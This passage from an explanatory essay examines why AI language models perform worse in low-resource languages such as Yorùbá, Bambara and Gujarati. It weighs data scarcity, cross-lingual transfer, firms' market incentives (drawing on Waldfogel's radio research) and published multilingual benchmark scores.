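A score of zero means that the mixed model needed 84 billion tokens, half of them in the language tested, so the second language neither helped nor hurt. A positive score means that text in the second language replaced some of the text needed in the language tested.

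Most language pairs scored below zero. The average was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't, which corresponds to needing roughly 12% and 20% more text in the language tested. Closely related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Indonesian and Malay, scored higher. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Urdu and Pashto scored poorly with every partner.

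These scores probably understate how much transfer helps a language with little text. The models had 2 billion parameters, and the team found that larger ones transfer better. Most of the scores are also estimates, since the team directly tested only pairs of relatively well-resourced languages, and other languages can add more when text is scarce. Bush and colleagues cite an estimate that multilingual training can help a low-resource language as much as enlarging its corpus by up to a third. A third more text would bring Swahili in MADLAD-400 to about a billion tokens, and English would still have roughly 2,700 times as many.

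Transfer also reduces the training needed when developers start from an existing model. In the *ATLAS* experiments, adapting a multilingual model to one language gave better results than training a new one until the training reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, far more text than most languages have. *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) describes adapting Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, by training it on four chips for one pass through a Macedonian corpus. Transfer helps speech models too. *Speech LLMs in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2025) used Italian to stand in for a language with few recordings. Earlier training on English or Spanish helped a great deal with 10 or 15 hours of Italian, and much less with 100 to 200.

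The strongest evidence against "no workaround" is that the largest models trained mainly on English lost only 4 points in Kazakh in Beibitkhan's test, although Kazakh has a tiny fraction as much text as English. Loss measures how well a model predicts wording, and a model may transfer facts and reasoning between languages more easily than grammar. This result weakens the claim that a language with little text must have a poor model, though it doesn't show that data is unimportant.

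### The quality of the text

Some of the text in a corpus is labelled as the wrong language. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked more than 80 people, mostly language researchers, to mark which lines of real web pages were in their language. They then tested eight language detectors on the marked lines. GlotLID, the detector used to build FineWeb2, averaged 93 out of 100 on Bible translations and 69 on the web pages, across the languages it covers in each set. The two sets contain different languages, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a drop is unsurprising because GlotLID was trained mainly on Bible text for many of its rarer languages.

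For many languages, most of the available text is religious. If a model learned Ewe mainly from scripture, its training data would include few words for bank charges or phone repairs. A language detector trained on religious text also tends to pick out more of it from the web, so collecting more pages may not add much variety.

Machine translation causes a different problem. A website owner can use it to publish a site in fifty languages at almost no cost, and the translations may be full of mistakes. In English, these pages are mixed with an enormous amount of original writing, but in a language with few websites they can make up much of the corpus. A model trained on them learns the mistakes as normal usage.

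Developers can also use one model to write training text for another, but the first model must already work in the language. *Kakugo* (2026) describes models for 54 low-resource languages trained this way. The team chose most of the languages from those with at least 50,000 documents in FineWeb2. Below that level, they expected the first model to be unreliable.

Much speech has never been written down. Radio programmes and conversations could supply words that no website contains, but a text model can use them only after someone has transcribed them. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* reports on a month of work in Mali, where ten native speakers corrected automatic transcripts of 53 hours of Bambara. They needed about 30 hours to produce an accurate transcript of one hour of speech.

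### How much text a language needs

No single minimum applies, because some tasks need far more text than others. Published estimates include the following:

- **Writing grammatical sentences:** about 100 megabytes of text, according to *Goldfish* (2024), a project that trained small models for 350 languages, each on one language.
- **Competitive results in African languages from a small model:** less than a gigabyte. *SozKZ* (2026), a project to build small Kazakh models, cites this result as a challenge to the belief that models need huge corpora.
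- **Representing the meaning of sentences:** a vocabulary of about 25,000 words, beyond which Chang and Basit (2025), in *How many words does it take to understand a low-resource language?*, found little improvement. They used widely spoken languages as stand-ins for low-resource ones.
- **Counting as well-resourced for translation:** one million sentences paired with their translations. Bush and colleagues attribute this threshold to Meta's project No Language Left Behind.

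By these standards, Swahili has plenty of text. Its 570 million words in FineWeb2 come to more than three gigabytes, about thirty times the *Goldfish* threshold, and even Faroese is well above that threshold. But a model that writes grammatical Swahili can still get the dose of a medicine wrong, and none of these estimates gives the amount of text needed to match English. A shortage of text may explain why a model can barely write Tigrinya or Bambara, but for Swahili and Hindi it can explain only why the model isn't as good as in English.

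### Whether money can supply the data

The main objection to this explanation is that developers can pay for data. A hundred megabytes of Bambara text, at about six bytes per word, is about 17 million words, or around 1,850 hours of speech at an ordinary talking speed. If each hour of speech took 30 hours to transcribe, the work would take about 56,000 hours, or a year for 28 people. At $5 an hour, their wages would total $280,000, which is very little for a company that spends billions on computing.

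Recordings are also easier to get than transcripts. Luger (2025) describes a public collection of more than 821,000 hours of speech in at least 89 languages, though without transcripts it can't replace written text.

Developers have also ignored text that already existed. *Goldfish* gives two examples from 2022. Meta trained XGLM on over 7,000 times as much Norwegian as Quechua, although Quechua has more native speakers. BLOOM, built by an international group of researchers, included 0.07 megabytes, or roughly 12,000 words, of Akan, a language of Ghana with 8 million native speakers. Other projects had collected much more text in these languages, so a shortage of text alone doesn't explain these figures.

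Defenders of the missing-data view can reply that building a corpus takes people who can do the work, as well as money. Literacy in Bambara is low, so there may not be 28 suitable transcribers available. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues could find no more than one volunteer for many of their languages. Some volunteers also ran out of pages to mark, although existing detectors had chosen the pages and may have missed others.

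Differences in spelling can also limit the available data. People in Aruba and Curaçao speak essentially the same creole, but Aruba spells words according to their origins and Curaçao according to their sound. Bush and colleagues note that this divides the writing of at most 350,000 speakers into two smaller corpora. Major translation systems added the Aruban form in 2022 and Curaçao's only in 2024. Romani has the same problem on a larger scale. Microsoft's *AI for Europe, in Europe’s own languages* (2026) describes it as having millions of speakers, many dialects that are not always mutually intelligible, and little agreement on a common form. A firm could choose one spelling and pay people to use it, but the resulting model might suit only some speakers, and it isn't clear that a firm should make that choice.

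Speakers may also refuse to cooperate. Microsoft is working on Romani with a Roma-led institute. Inbal Becker-Reshef, who co-wrote the adoption study, worked on models for Inuktitut, a language of the Canadian Arctic. She says in an account by Microsoft that Nunavut's territorial government would not have trusted or used the models if the team had not worked closely with it. Owners can withdraw permission to use their texts. Researchers long relied on JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witness publications in some 300 languages, until they were no longer allowed to use it. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues describe such withdrawals as a growing trend.

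This reply is convincing for Romani, Bambara and many smaller languages, where a large budget would not quickly produce a good corpus. It is much weaker for the languages with the most speakers. Gujarati has a settled spelling, tens of millions of literate speakers and a newspaper, *Mumbai Samachar*, that has been published since 1822. A developer that wanted more Gujarati text could license archives, scan books and hire writers. Gujarati remains scarce on the web partly because nobody has paid enough to end the shortage.

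## The case that firms' choice of markets explains the gaps

An AI firm that could pay for more Gujarati text but does not has either judged that the money would earn more elsewhere or never considered the question. Both count as a choice of market. If such choices explain the gaps in quality, they also largely explain the missing data. Developers would lack text in some languages because the speakers can't pay enough to make collecting it worthwhile.

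Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat, argues in an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that market forces "have not mobilized the necessary investment" because competition draws money into a few leading models built for a few dominant languages. He also blames the gaps on limited data and the way developers design their models. The essay has no figures on what firms spend. But economists have studied the same pattern in other industries since the 1970s and found that a firm can neglect a group of customers without being prejudiced against them.

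### Fixed costs and the choice of products

In 1962 Milton Friedman argued that markets make conformity unnecessary. An election has one winner, but shops can sell different things to people with different tastes. This works well if the cost of making something rises in proportion to the amount made. It works less well for products with large fixed costs, because they need a minimum number of customers to exist at all. *Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 1999) gives the example of someone who wants Afghan food in Fargo, North Dakota. However much that person likes it, Fargo will have an Afghan restaurant only if enough other people there want one too.

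Michael Spence worked out the theory in 1976. In his model, each product has a fixed cost and competes with others that are similar but not identical. A firm sells a product if the revenue covers the fixed cost and the cost of each unit. As Waldfogel summarises it, the result depends on two things:

- **Whether the firm can charge customers different prices.** With a single price, some buyers pay less than the product is worth to them, and others who would have paid something don't buy. The firm then collects only part of the product's value, and may drop a product that is worth more than it costs.
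- **How many customers the product takes from similar ones.** A firm counts a customer won from a rival as a full gain, although the customer may be only slightly better off. This can lead firms to spend too much on the same group.

Both effects could occur in AI. Several developers pay to improve their models in English, partly to win customers from one another, while none may find it profitable to improve Amharic.

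Waldfogel introduced the term "preference externality" for how the number of people with similar needs affects how well the market serves each of them. The effect can be negative when tastes differ. In one of his examples, a fruit seller needs ten customers to stay in business. Five people buy only apples, and five prefer bananas but will buy apples if there is nothing else. An apple seller can survive on these ten. Then five people arrive who buy only bananas. A banana seller can now attract ten customers, so the apple seller is left with five and closes, and the people who buy only apples have nothing to buy.

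Bilingual speakers could have the same effect on an AI product. Suppose a company in Lagos sells an assistant that works in Yorùbá, and its best-paying customers are professionals who also speak English. If a better English model draws them away, the company may no longer cover its fixed costs, and people who speak only Yorùbá would lose the product.

### Radio stations for Black and white listeners

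Waldfogel tested the theory on American radio. Like software, a radio station costs the same to run however many people use it. A signal reaches only one area, so each city is a separate market, and the mix of listeners varies between them. Black and white Americans had sharply different tastes in programmes. Using 1997 data on 246 markets, he compared the number of stations aimed at each group with the size of that group and of the rest of the population.

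The share of the population listening to radio rose by 2% for each additional million people in a market. But people benefited mostly from having more of their own group in the market. The number of stations aimed at Black listeners grew with the Black population but not with the white population, and a larger white population may have reduced it. Black people's listening followed the same pattern, and Waldfogel found similar divisions between Hispanic and non-Hispanic listeners and between young and old. A Black listener in a city with few Black residents therefore had little to choose from, even if the city was large. The published version, *Preference Externalities* (2003), describes the effects between groups as much smaller than those within them, and inconsistent in direction.

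The same pattern holds for language. Oberholzer and Waldfogel report that Spanish-language local news reached many American cities as their Hispanic populations became large enough to pay for it.

George and Peukert (2017) point out another possible reason why people in larger minority groups listen or read more. They may have wider social networks, which make news and music more rewarding because there are more people to discuss them with. In that case, the extra stations might not cause the extra listening. Waldfogel's finding about where the stations are would still hold, but adding a station would do less for a small group than his results suggest. Similarly, a better Yorùbá model might attract few new users if people take up AI mainly because their friends have.

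Fewer stations for a smaller group is also not proof that the market treats the group badly. A planner who cared equally about every listener would build fewer stations for small groups too, because each one costs the same and benefits fewer people. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, therefore asked whether small groups got less than such a planner would give them. They worked in four steps:

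1. They estimated from listening data how much each group listens to each kind of station.
2. They used these estimates, with a model of when stations enter a market, to infer the fixed cost of a station.
3. They calculated which mix of stations would be best for listeners as a whole, after costs.
4. They worked out how heavily a planner would have to weight each group's welfare to choose the mix that actually existed.

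The planner would have to count a white listener's welfare two to three times as heavily as a Black listener's, and a non-Hispanic listener's 1.5 to 2 times as heavily as a Hispanic listener's. This can happen even if no station owner values listeners this way. Berry and colleagues attribute the smaller ratio for Hispanic listeners to listening patterns. For example, Hispanic people listened to stations aimed at other groups more than Black people did.

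Radio stations earn their money from advertisers, who may pay much less for an audience than the programme is worth to its listeners. Siegelman and Waldfogel (2001), in *Race and radio*, expect stations to leave out worthwhile programmes for this reason, especially programmes for small minorities. A free chatbot has the same problem if its income depends on advertising or on persuading users to subscribe.

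Unlike local radio, AI can serve every Swahili speaker with a phone, wherever they live. Waldfogel expected satellites and the internet to help people whose tastes are unusual in their own town, because they let a firm serve scattered customers together. Swahili has about 95 million speakers, so a developer deciding whether to invest in it would have more reason to worry about how much they can pay than about how many there are.

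### An investment that fails the firm's test

The following example uses invented numbers. A firm is deciding whether to improve its model in each of two languages. The work costs $5 million a year per language, and serving each user costs another $1 a year. The firm has to charge all speakers of a language the same price.

The first language has 200,000 users, each of whom would pay $30 a year for the improvement. The second has 20 million users, most of them poor. One million are professionals and business owners who would each pay $5.50 a year, and the other 19 million would each pay $1.20.

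The firm invests if the added revenue, after the cost of serving users, is more than $5 million. In the first language it charges $30 and has $5.8 million left after serving everyone, so it goes ahead. In the second it has two sensible options:

- At $5.50, only the million richer users buy. Revenue is $5.5 million, and $4.5 million remains after serving them.
- At $1.20, everyone buys. Revenue is $24 million, but serving 20 million people costs $20 million, which leaves $4 million.

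Neither covers the fixed cost, so the firm leaves the second language out. For society, the test is whether the benefit to users is greater than the full cost. If the benefit is what people would be willing to pay, it comes to

1 million × $5.50 + 19 million × $1.20 = $28.3 million,

or $8.3 million after the cost of serving them.

| Millions of dollars a year | Few rich speakers | Many poor speakers |
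|---|---|---|
| Revenue after serving users | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| Benefit after serving users | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| Fixed cost | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Firm's gain or loss | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| Society's gain | +0.8 | +3.3 |

The firm improves the model in the language with a few rich speakers and not in the one with many poor speakers, although improving it in the second would do about four times as much good.

The second language fails partly because its speakers would pay such different amounts. In the first, everyone would pay $30, so the firm can collect the full value of its work. Kremer (2015) makes the same argument about medicines. People value a vaccine very differently depending on their risk of catching the disease, while people who already have it value a cure more similarly. A drug company can therefore collect more of a cure's value, so it has a stronger reason to develop one, even if a vaccine would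 do as much good.

Charging different prices would solve the problem in the example. If the firm could charge professionals $5.50 and everyone else $1.20, it would have $8.3 million after serving users and would invest. AI firms already do this to some extent. In August 2025 OpenAI began selling its ChatGPT Go plan in India for 399 rupees a month, about a fifth of what its standard subscription cost there. But a national price is still the same for a software engineer in Bengaluru and a farmer in Odisha.

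Only added revenue counts in the firm's decision. Suppose half the professionals already subscribe and use the model in English. They would like a better version in their own language, but they pay a flat fee, so the firm would earn nothing more from them. At $5.50, the amount left after serving new customers would fall from $4.5 million to $2.25 million. In countries such as India, Nigeria and Kenya, a firm could have many paying customers and still earn almost nothing extra by improving the model in local languages, because the people with the most to spend usually know English.

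Willingness to pay also understates how much the improvement helps poor people. Someone who earns $2 a day might offer only $1.20 for a service that would help them far more than a $30 improvement helps a rich user, so some economists would give the poor person's benefit extra weight. Others reply that if people would pay less for a service than it costs, giving them the money would be better. That objection doesn't apply here, because the 20 million users together value the improvement at more than it costs.

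### Research papers and the wealth of speakers

Researchers asked similar questions about language technology before chatbots became popular. In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) tried to measure how far researchers had met the world's need for this technology, and whether the work had gone to the languages with the most speakers or the richest speakers.

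They first defined the utility of a technology in a language *l* as

*u<sub>l</sub>* = performance in the language / best possible performance.

Where nobody knew the best possible performance, they used the best result in any language. They then defined the language's share of world demand from its number of speakers, *n<sub>l</sub>*:

*d<sub>l</sub>* = *n<sub>l</sub>*<sup>τ</sup> / the sum of *n*<sup>τ</sup> over all languages.

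The value τ represents a choice about what matters. If it is 1, every speaker counts equally, so Mandarin counts for far more than Icelandic. If it is 0, every language counts equally. The overall score is

*M*<sub>τ</sub> = the sum of *d<sub>l</sub>* × *u<sub>l</sub>* over all languages,

which ranges from 0, when nobody benefits, to 1, when every language has perfect technology. Imagine a world with two languages, one with 90 speakers and a perfect translator and one with 10 speakers and none. The score is 0.9 if every speaker counts equally and 0.5 if every language does.

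For translation out of English, Blasi and colleagues found a score of 0.25 when each language was weighted by its number of speakers, and about 0.005 when all languages counted equally. Published results for this task covered only 101 of the world's 6,500 or so languages. Speech synthesis covered more than 630, but for most of these the speech was about half as good as in English. Question-answering tests covered 17 languages.

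Need was a poor predictor of which languages researchers studied. Blasi and colleagues list German and Malayalam, a language of southern India, as each having about 30 million speakers who appear not to know English. They found 25 studies of translation from German into English and 33 from English into German, but none in either direction for Malayalam.

To explain the pattern, they searched more than 60,000 papers in the field's main archive for language names. They also assigned each language a share of national income in proportion to its number of speakers. For example, Nahuatl's 1.7 million speakers make up about 1.3% of Mexico's population, so it was assigned 1.3% of Mexico's gross domestic product (GDP).

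They then fitted nine statistical models. Each had two parts, one for the number of papers on a language and one for the extra chance that it had none, and each part could use GDP, the number of speakers or neither. Blasi and colleagues compared how well the models predicted languages they had not seen. The model that used GDP in both parts did best, and these three results show by how much:

| Used in both parts | Distance behind the best model | Standard error |
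|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0 | – |
| Number of speakers | 69.8 | 13.2 |
| Neither | 437.1 | 46.9 |

GDP's lead over speaker numbers is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. But the number of speakers still gave 84% of the improvement that GDP gave over knowing nothing about a language. Blasi and colleagues conclude that users' economic strength, more than their number, drives the development of language technology, but they call the investigation preliminary.

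This evidence is a count of papers, not of company spending, which is its biggest limitation for judging AI firms. A professor in Munich may study German because it is the language around her, and rich countries employ more professors, so GDP could predict the number of papers even if no researcher had thought about customers. The count also leaves out work that companies keep secret and papers published outside the archive. For instance, a Japanese society's 2020 conference produced 396 papers that were not in the archive.

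GDP and speaker numbers also tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The GDP figures are rough, because they rest on the assumption that Nahuatl speakers earn as much as other Mexicans. Since richer countries produce more text, researchers may have chosen their languages because more data was available rather than because the markets were worth more.

Other studies can't easily settle the question. *Surveying the Technology Support of Languages* (Grützner-Zahn, Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) reviewed eight projects, including this one, that measured how well technology supports different languages. All eight found large inequalities, but their measures differed so much that comparing the results was essentially impossible. Some counted tools, while others counted datasets or assessed quality, and half covered only one or two kinds of technology. Later researchers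 have compared the scores of models themselves with the wealth of speakers.

### What AI firms do and say

Software companies have long had reason to rank languages by market size. In 2003 Mark Davis, a founder of the Unicode Consortium, which sets the standards for displaying the world's scripts on computers, published a breakdown of world GDP by language. Davis (2003) wanted to persuade firms to translate their products, and pointed out that English accounted for only about 30% of the world economy. Dozens of languages with less than 0.9% each, including Swahili, Amharic and Gujarati, together accounted for about as much as Chinese, but a firm would have had to pay for dozens of translations to reach them all.

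The order in which a product adds languages is more direct evidence. Apple launched Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones and computers, in US English in October 2024. It added French, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Chinese in spring 2025, and Danish, Dutch, Norwegian, Swedish, Turkish and Vietnamese later that year. Hindi was still missing at the end of 2025, although it has about 600 million speakers and Danish has about 6 million.

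A company that sells expensive phones might choose this order. The order also roughly fits the supply of text, because Danes have written a great deal online. Russian is a better test because it has more text than French, Chinese or Hindi in the web corpus that Longpre and colleagues studied, yet Apple had not added it by the end of 2025 either. A lack of text can't explain that omission. Apple stopped selling its products in Russia in 2022, though Russia's war in Ukraine makes this an unusual case.

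OpenAI's new vocabulary for GPT-4o also fits the view that firms choose which markets to serve. The token premium fell sharply for Telugu and Hindi, which have very many speakers, and rose slightly for Santali, which has several million. But this could happen without anyone deciding it, since an automatic procedure builds the vocabulary from whatever text is most common.

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news article on the company's IPO filings. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so Anthropic earned more than 40 times as much per inhabitant there as in the rest of the world. The article also reports that less than 20% of revenue came from subscriptions and that about 47% of sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google.

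A company with such customers has a strong reason to put American businesses first. But revenue by country is a poor guide to revenue by language. A bank in Frankfurt may use Claude mainly to write computer code with instructions in English, and a shop in Texas may use it in Spanish. The figures also reflect past investment decisions. If a model works badly in Amharic, few Ethiopians will pay for it, and the low revenue will then seem to justify the lack of investment.

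Firms' statements about their plans tend to be too general to reveal much about languages. When Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, it said it would use the money to meet demand from businesses, fund safety research and expand internationally (Anthropic, 2025). International expansion could mean improving its models' Hindi or opening a sales office in Tokyo.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its IPO prospectus, says the company is a public benefit corporation. The law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors could therefore spend money on a language that will never pay for itself, but this duty doesn't require them to.

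Anthropic could certainly afford to transcribe enough Bambara speech for a basic corpus. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The $280,000 estimated earlier for the transcription is less than one part in 400,000 of that. The commentary also describes using AI to improve AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Work on any one language then has to compete with that goal for engineers and computing, even if supporting the language would be profitable. So a language may be left out for reasons that have little to do with its speakers' incomes.

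### Decisions and habits

None of this evidence proves that a particular firm compared the profit from two languages and rejected one. Some choices are clearly deliberate, such as Apple's plan to add languages in phases, but many others look more like habit. The makers of the dataset discussed on Hugging Face kept only English documents, and other developers filtered multilingual text with rules written for English. The tiny amount of Akan in BLOOM's training data is especially hard to explain by profit, because the international researchers who built the model had no product to sell.

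Blasi and colleagues found the same habit in research. Many papers never named the language they studied, which was usually English. Papers on several languages were not cited more than papers on one, so researchers had little professional reason to study more languages.

This kind of habit can sustain itself. A team that doesn't test its model in Amharic sees no bad scores in it, and people who tried the model once and gave up don't complain. Managers then see a market with few users and no reported problems, even if the model works badly there.

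Habit can also cost firms money. Davis wrote that he published his figures because many people in the industry "don't realize how important it is" to adapt products to other languages. In radio, Siegelman and Waldfogel found signs that policies to promote minority ownership of stations increased the amount of programming for minorities. New owners who cared only about profit would have had no reason to change a mix of programmes that was already the most profitable, so either the old owners had missed opportunities or the new ones were willing to earn less.

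The remedy depends on whether a firm neglects a language by decision or by habit. If it has overlooked a profitable language, a published test or a few well-informed employees might be enough to correct the oversight. If it has correctly worked out that the language would lose money, better information will only confirm the decision, and someone else will have to cover the loss or require the firm to accept it. The sharp fall in Telugu's token premium suggests that at least some of the old gap was habit, because incomes in southern India changed far less between the two vocabularies. The new vocabulary reduced costs for hundreds of millions of people.

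### Abilities that languages share

Cross-lingual transfer weakens the argument from segment choice. A radio station that plays country music does nothing for someone who wants gospel, but training a model in English can also improve it in Swahili. Money that firms spend to please American customers therefore benefits other users. In Beibitkhan's test, the best models did almost as well in Kazakh as in English, though their developers probably did not make Kazakh a priority. If most of a model's ability is common to all languages, a firm can neglect a language and still serve its speakers fairly well.

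Blasi and colleagues took a different view in 2021, describing moving technology from one language to another as "non-automatic, costly, and technically challenging". Today's large models, which came later, transfer far more, but parts of the work remain specific to each language or place. Each language needs an efficient vocabulary, native-speaker raters and good tests, and speech systems need recordings of it. Knowledge about the United States also doesn't automatically carry over to other countries, as the low scores on Nigerian questions in *NaijaFacts* show.

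Shared ability lowers the fixed cost of serving each additional language. In the invented example, the firm did not invest in the language with 20 million users because it could recover only $4.5 million of the $5 million cost. If training on other languages cut that cost by a fifth, to $4 million, the firm would invest. Shared ability can therefore make it profitable to serve large languages even when most of their speakers are poor.

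It does much less for small languages. For a language with 100,000 users and the same mix of incomes, the firm could recover at most $22,500 a year, from 5,000 people paying $5.50 each, less the cost of serving them. The benefit to all 100,000 users, measured by what they would pay, is only $41,500 after the cost of serving them. Almost any useful amount of testing and data collection would cost more than the firm could recover. Much of it would also cost more than the benefit to users, unless the benefit to poor people counts for more than they can pay. Schlaepfer, who wants governments to act, accepts that large investments in thousands of languages are unrealistic. He asks governments to set clear criteria for which languages should come first.

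## The case that competition and better models will close the gaps

A firm that leaves out a language this year may add it next year, when the work has become cheaper or its other markets have stopped growing. Optimists therefore see the gaps as temporary. They expect progress in English to carry over to other languages, and large firms to look for users in poorer countries once most people in rich ones have a chatbot. They also expect falling costs to let local companies serve customers whom the large firms ignore.

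### Cheaper ways to serve few customers

Waldfogel set out his ideas for general readers in a 2007 book, *The Tyranny of the Market*, and several supporters of free markets replied on their blogs. The economist Tyler Cowen praised the book's account of fixed costs but rejected its conclusion. In a review also titled *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), he objected to the book's opening example, the lack of radio stations in thinly populated areas, because satellite and internet radio already reached those areas. He also noted that the book gives $900 million as the average cost of developing a drug without mentioning that regulation accounts for some of it. Fixed costs can fall if rules or methods change.

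Glen Whitman, another economist, argued in *Waldfogel's Wiffle Bat* (2007) that if people don't value a product enough to cover its fixed cost, making it would be a waste, so its absence is a success of the market. He also expected growing markets to serve rarer tastes. If one person in 10,000 wants something, a town of 50,000 has five customers, but the world has about 800,000. He accused Waldfogel of comparing markets with a perfect world instead of with an institution that might do better. *Waldfogel’s “Tyranny of the Market”* (2007), a post on another economics blog, adds that a tax makes people pay for things they don't want, whereas a missing product is only a trade that might have happened.

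Whitman had read Waldfogel's magazine column but not the book. His first argument assumes that a firm can collect what its product is worth. In the earlier example of a language with 20 million mostly poor users, the improvement was worth $28.3 million a year and cost $25 million in all, but no single price covered the cost. His argument about growing markets is stronger, especially for a product that people can use on a phone anywhere.

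Entrepreneurs can also reduce the fixed cost. Cable television made it cheaper to run a channel, and Americans soon had channels devoted to history and fishing. Ilya Somin, a law professor, thinks markets generally serve minority tastes well. But in *Waldfogel and Schwartz Reconciled*, he accepts that markets could in theory offer too few products where fixed costs are high, as with cars, and too many where fixed costs are low, as with websites.

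AI has both kinds of costs. Training a leading model from scratch is expensive, like designing a car, while adapting an open-weight model to one more language costs much less and is closer to setting up a website. The Macedonian project described earlier used only four chips. If most of a model's ability comes from the expensive general training, each extra language should add little to the total cost.

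### Scores that AI firms publish

Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* (2024) acknowledges that the company's models "perform less strongly on low-resource languages". But *From LLM to NMT* (2024) found that Claude 3 Opus, a general-purpose model, translated better than strong competitors such as Google Translate and Meta's specialised NLLB-54B on a quarter of the language pairs tested, including some involving languages with very little text. This result is for translation into English, which requires a model to read a small language but not to write it.

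OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes a test in African languages that OpenAI's research partners created with fluent speakers. On its school science questions, GPT-4 scored 89.7% in English and 31.7% in Yorùbá, while GPT-4o scored 94.8% and 65.8%, halving the gap from 58 points to 29. In another of the African languages, OpenAI reports a rise from 6.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 71.4% for GPT-4o. Guessing would score about 25%, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must often have failed to pick an answer.

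A year later, OpenAI reported GPT-5's results on a different test, a professionally translated version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, so they can't be added to the earlier series. According to *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, a translation-industry article from Slator, GPT-5's reasoning version did slightly better than OpenAI's earlier o3 model in Swahili, Yorùbá, Hindi and five other languages, and slightly worse in Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish. That would narrow the gaps a little, but far less than GPT-4o did.

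Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for developers, has the longest series of scores. It gives each model's score on the same translated MMLU questions as a percentage of its English score. The table tracks the mid-priced Sonnet models.

| Model | Released | Test | Hindi | Swahili | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5 (second version) | October 2024 | MMLU | 89.3 | 83.9 | 64.9 |
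| Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | MMLU | 94.2 | 89.2 | 76.7 |
| Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | MMLU | 95.8 | 87.1 | 76.4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | MMLU | 96.7 | 91.1 | 79.7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 2026 | Global-MMLU | 98.5 | 96.9 | 93.6 |

Sonnet 3.7 scored almost 12 points higher in Yorùbá than Sonnet 3.5, probably in part because Anthropic let only the newer model reason at length before answering. Over the next seven months, the Yorùbá score rose by only 3 more points.

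The jump to Sonnet 5.5 is harder to interpret because the test changed. Anthropic was still using the older questions in July 2026 but had switched by November to Global-MMLU, from the AI company Cohere's research arm. Its makers hired professionals to check and correct translations. No Claude model appears in both of Anthropic's tables, so the 14-point rise reflects better models and possibly better questions. Better models probably account for much of it, because scores on the new test still depend heavily on the model. In Yorùbá, they range from 87.0% for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 98.5% for Fable 5.2, the strongest.

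Even at 98.5%, a quality gap remains. If Fable 5.2 got 95% of the questions right in English, it would get about 93.6% right in Yorùbá, making over a quarter more mistakes than in English. Anthropic also leaves out questions that the model did not answer or that its safety filters blocked. These make up as much as 1.7% of the total for any one score, slightly more than the remaining 1.5% gap.

Smaller models matter because they cost less. Haiku 4.5 scored 52.7% of its English result in Yorùbá on the older test, so Haiku 5.5's 87.0% suggests that progress eventually reaches cheap models. But a Spanish speaker can get 98.1% of Haiku 5.5's English performance, while a customer has to pay for Fable 5.2 to come equally close in Yorùbá. Chatbot users may not get to choose which model they use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that once users reach their limits, a "mini" version handles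 the rest of their questions. People on free plans are likely to reach those limits first.

Anthropic's reports on new models mostly give averages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its twin Mythos 5, published in June, has three multilingual tests:

- **Global-MMLU**, in 42 languages: 93.2%.
- **MILU**, in ten Indian languages and English, with questions that draw on Indian culture: 92.9%.
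- **INCLUDE**, in 44 languages, with questions from regional school and professional exams: 90.5%.

The September *System Card* for Fable 5.1 drops INCLUDE, the only one of the three benchmarks that tests local knowledge around the world. The card reports 94.0% on Global-MMLU and 93.0% on MILU. An average can hide a very weak language, since a model that scored 95% in 41 languages and 53% in a 42nd would still average 94%. Global-MMLU covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Somali and Shona, but the only sub-Saharan African languages in Anthropic's table of separate scores are Swahili and Yorùbá.

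Independent tests are less encouraging. On *AfrIFact*, GPT-5.2 did much worse in Swahili than in English, and the models in *NaijaFacts*, including Claude Opus 5, lost almost half their correct answers in Yorùbá. These tests measure different skills and mostly cover other models, so they don't directly contradict Anthropic's figures. MMLU may suit cross-lingual transfer unusually well, because its questions have been public since 2020 and cover subjects such as law and physics, on which English text is plentiful.

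### Larger models and the languages with the least text

If progress in English always carried over, making a model larger should narrow the gaps. de Curtò, Liz and de Zarzà (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual*, found a case in which it did the opposite. They compared two sizes of CLIP, a type of model that matches pictures with words. They gave each one 210 street scenes and 11 nouns, such as "road" and "pedestrian", in 13 languages, and recorded which part of the picture the model linked to each noun. Then they compared the region for the Basque word, for example, with the region for the English one:

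overlap = area that lies in both regions / area that lies in at least one of them.

An overlap of 1 means both words led the model to exactly the same place. Each model processed the pictures identically for every language, so the differences had to come from how it handled the words.

| Average overlap with English | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Nine languages with more text | 0.612 | 0.608 |
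| Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish | 0.498 | 0.465 |
| Gap | 0.114 | 0.143 |

The larger model's image-processing part had seven times as many parameters, and its text part was larger too. Overlap fell by 0.056 in Basque and 0.076 in Luxembourgish, but rose by 0.033 in Arabic. De Curtò and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained plenty of Arabic but little Basque or Luxembourgish. On their account, a larger model can make better use of existing text but can't compensate for a shortage of it. The model also linked words to the wrong places almost as strongly as it linked English words to the right ones, so discarding weak matches would not catch these errors.

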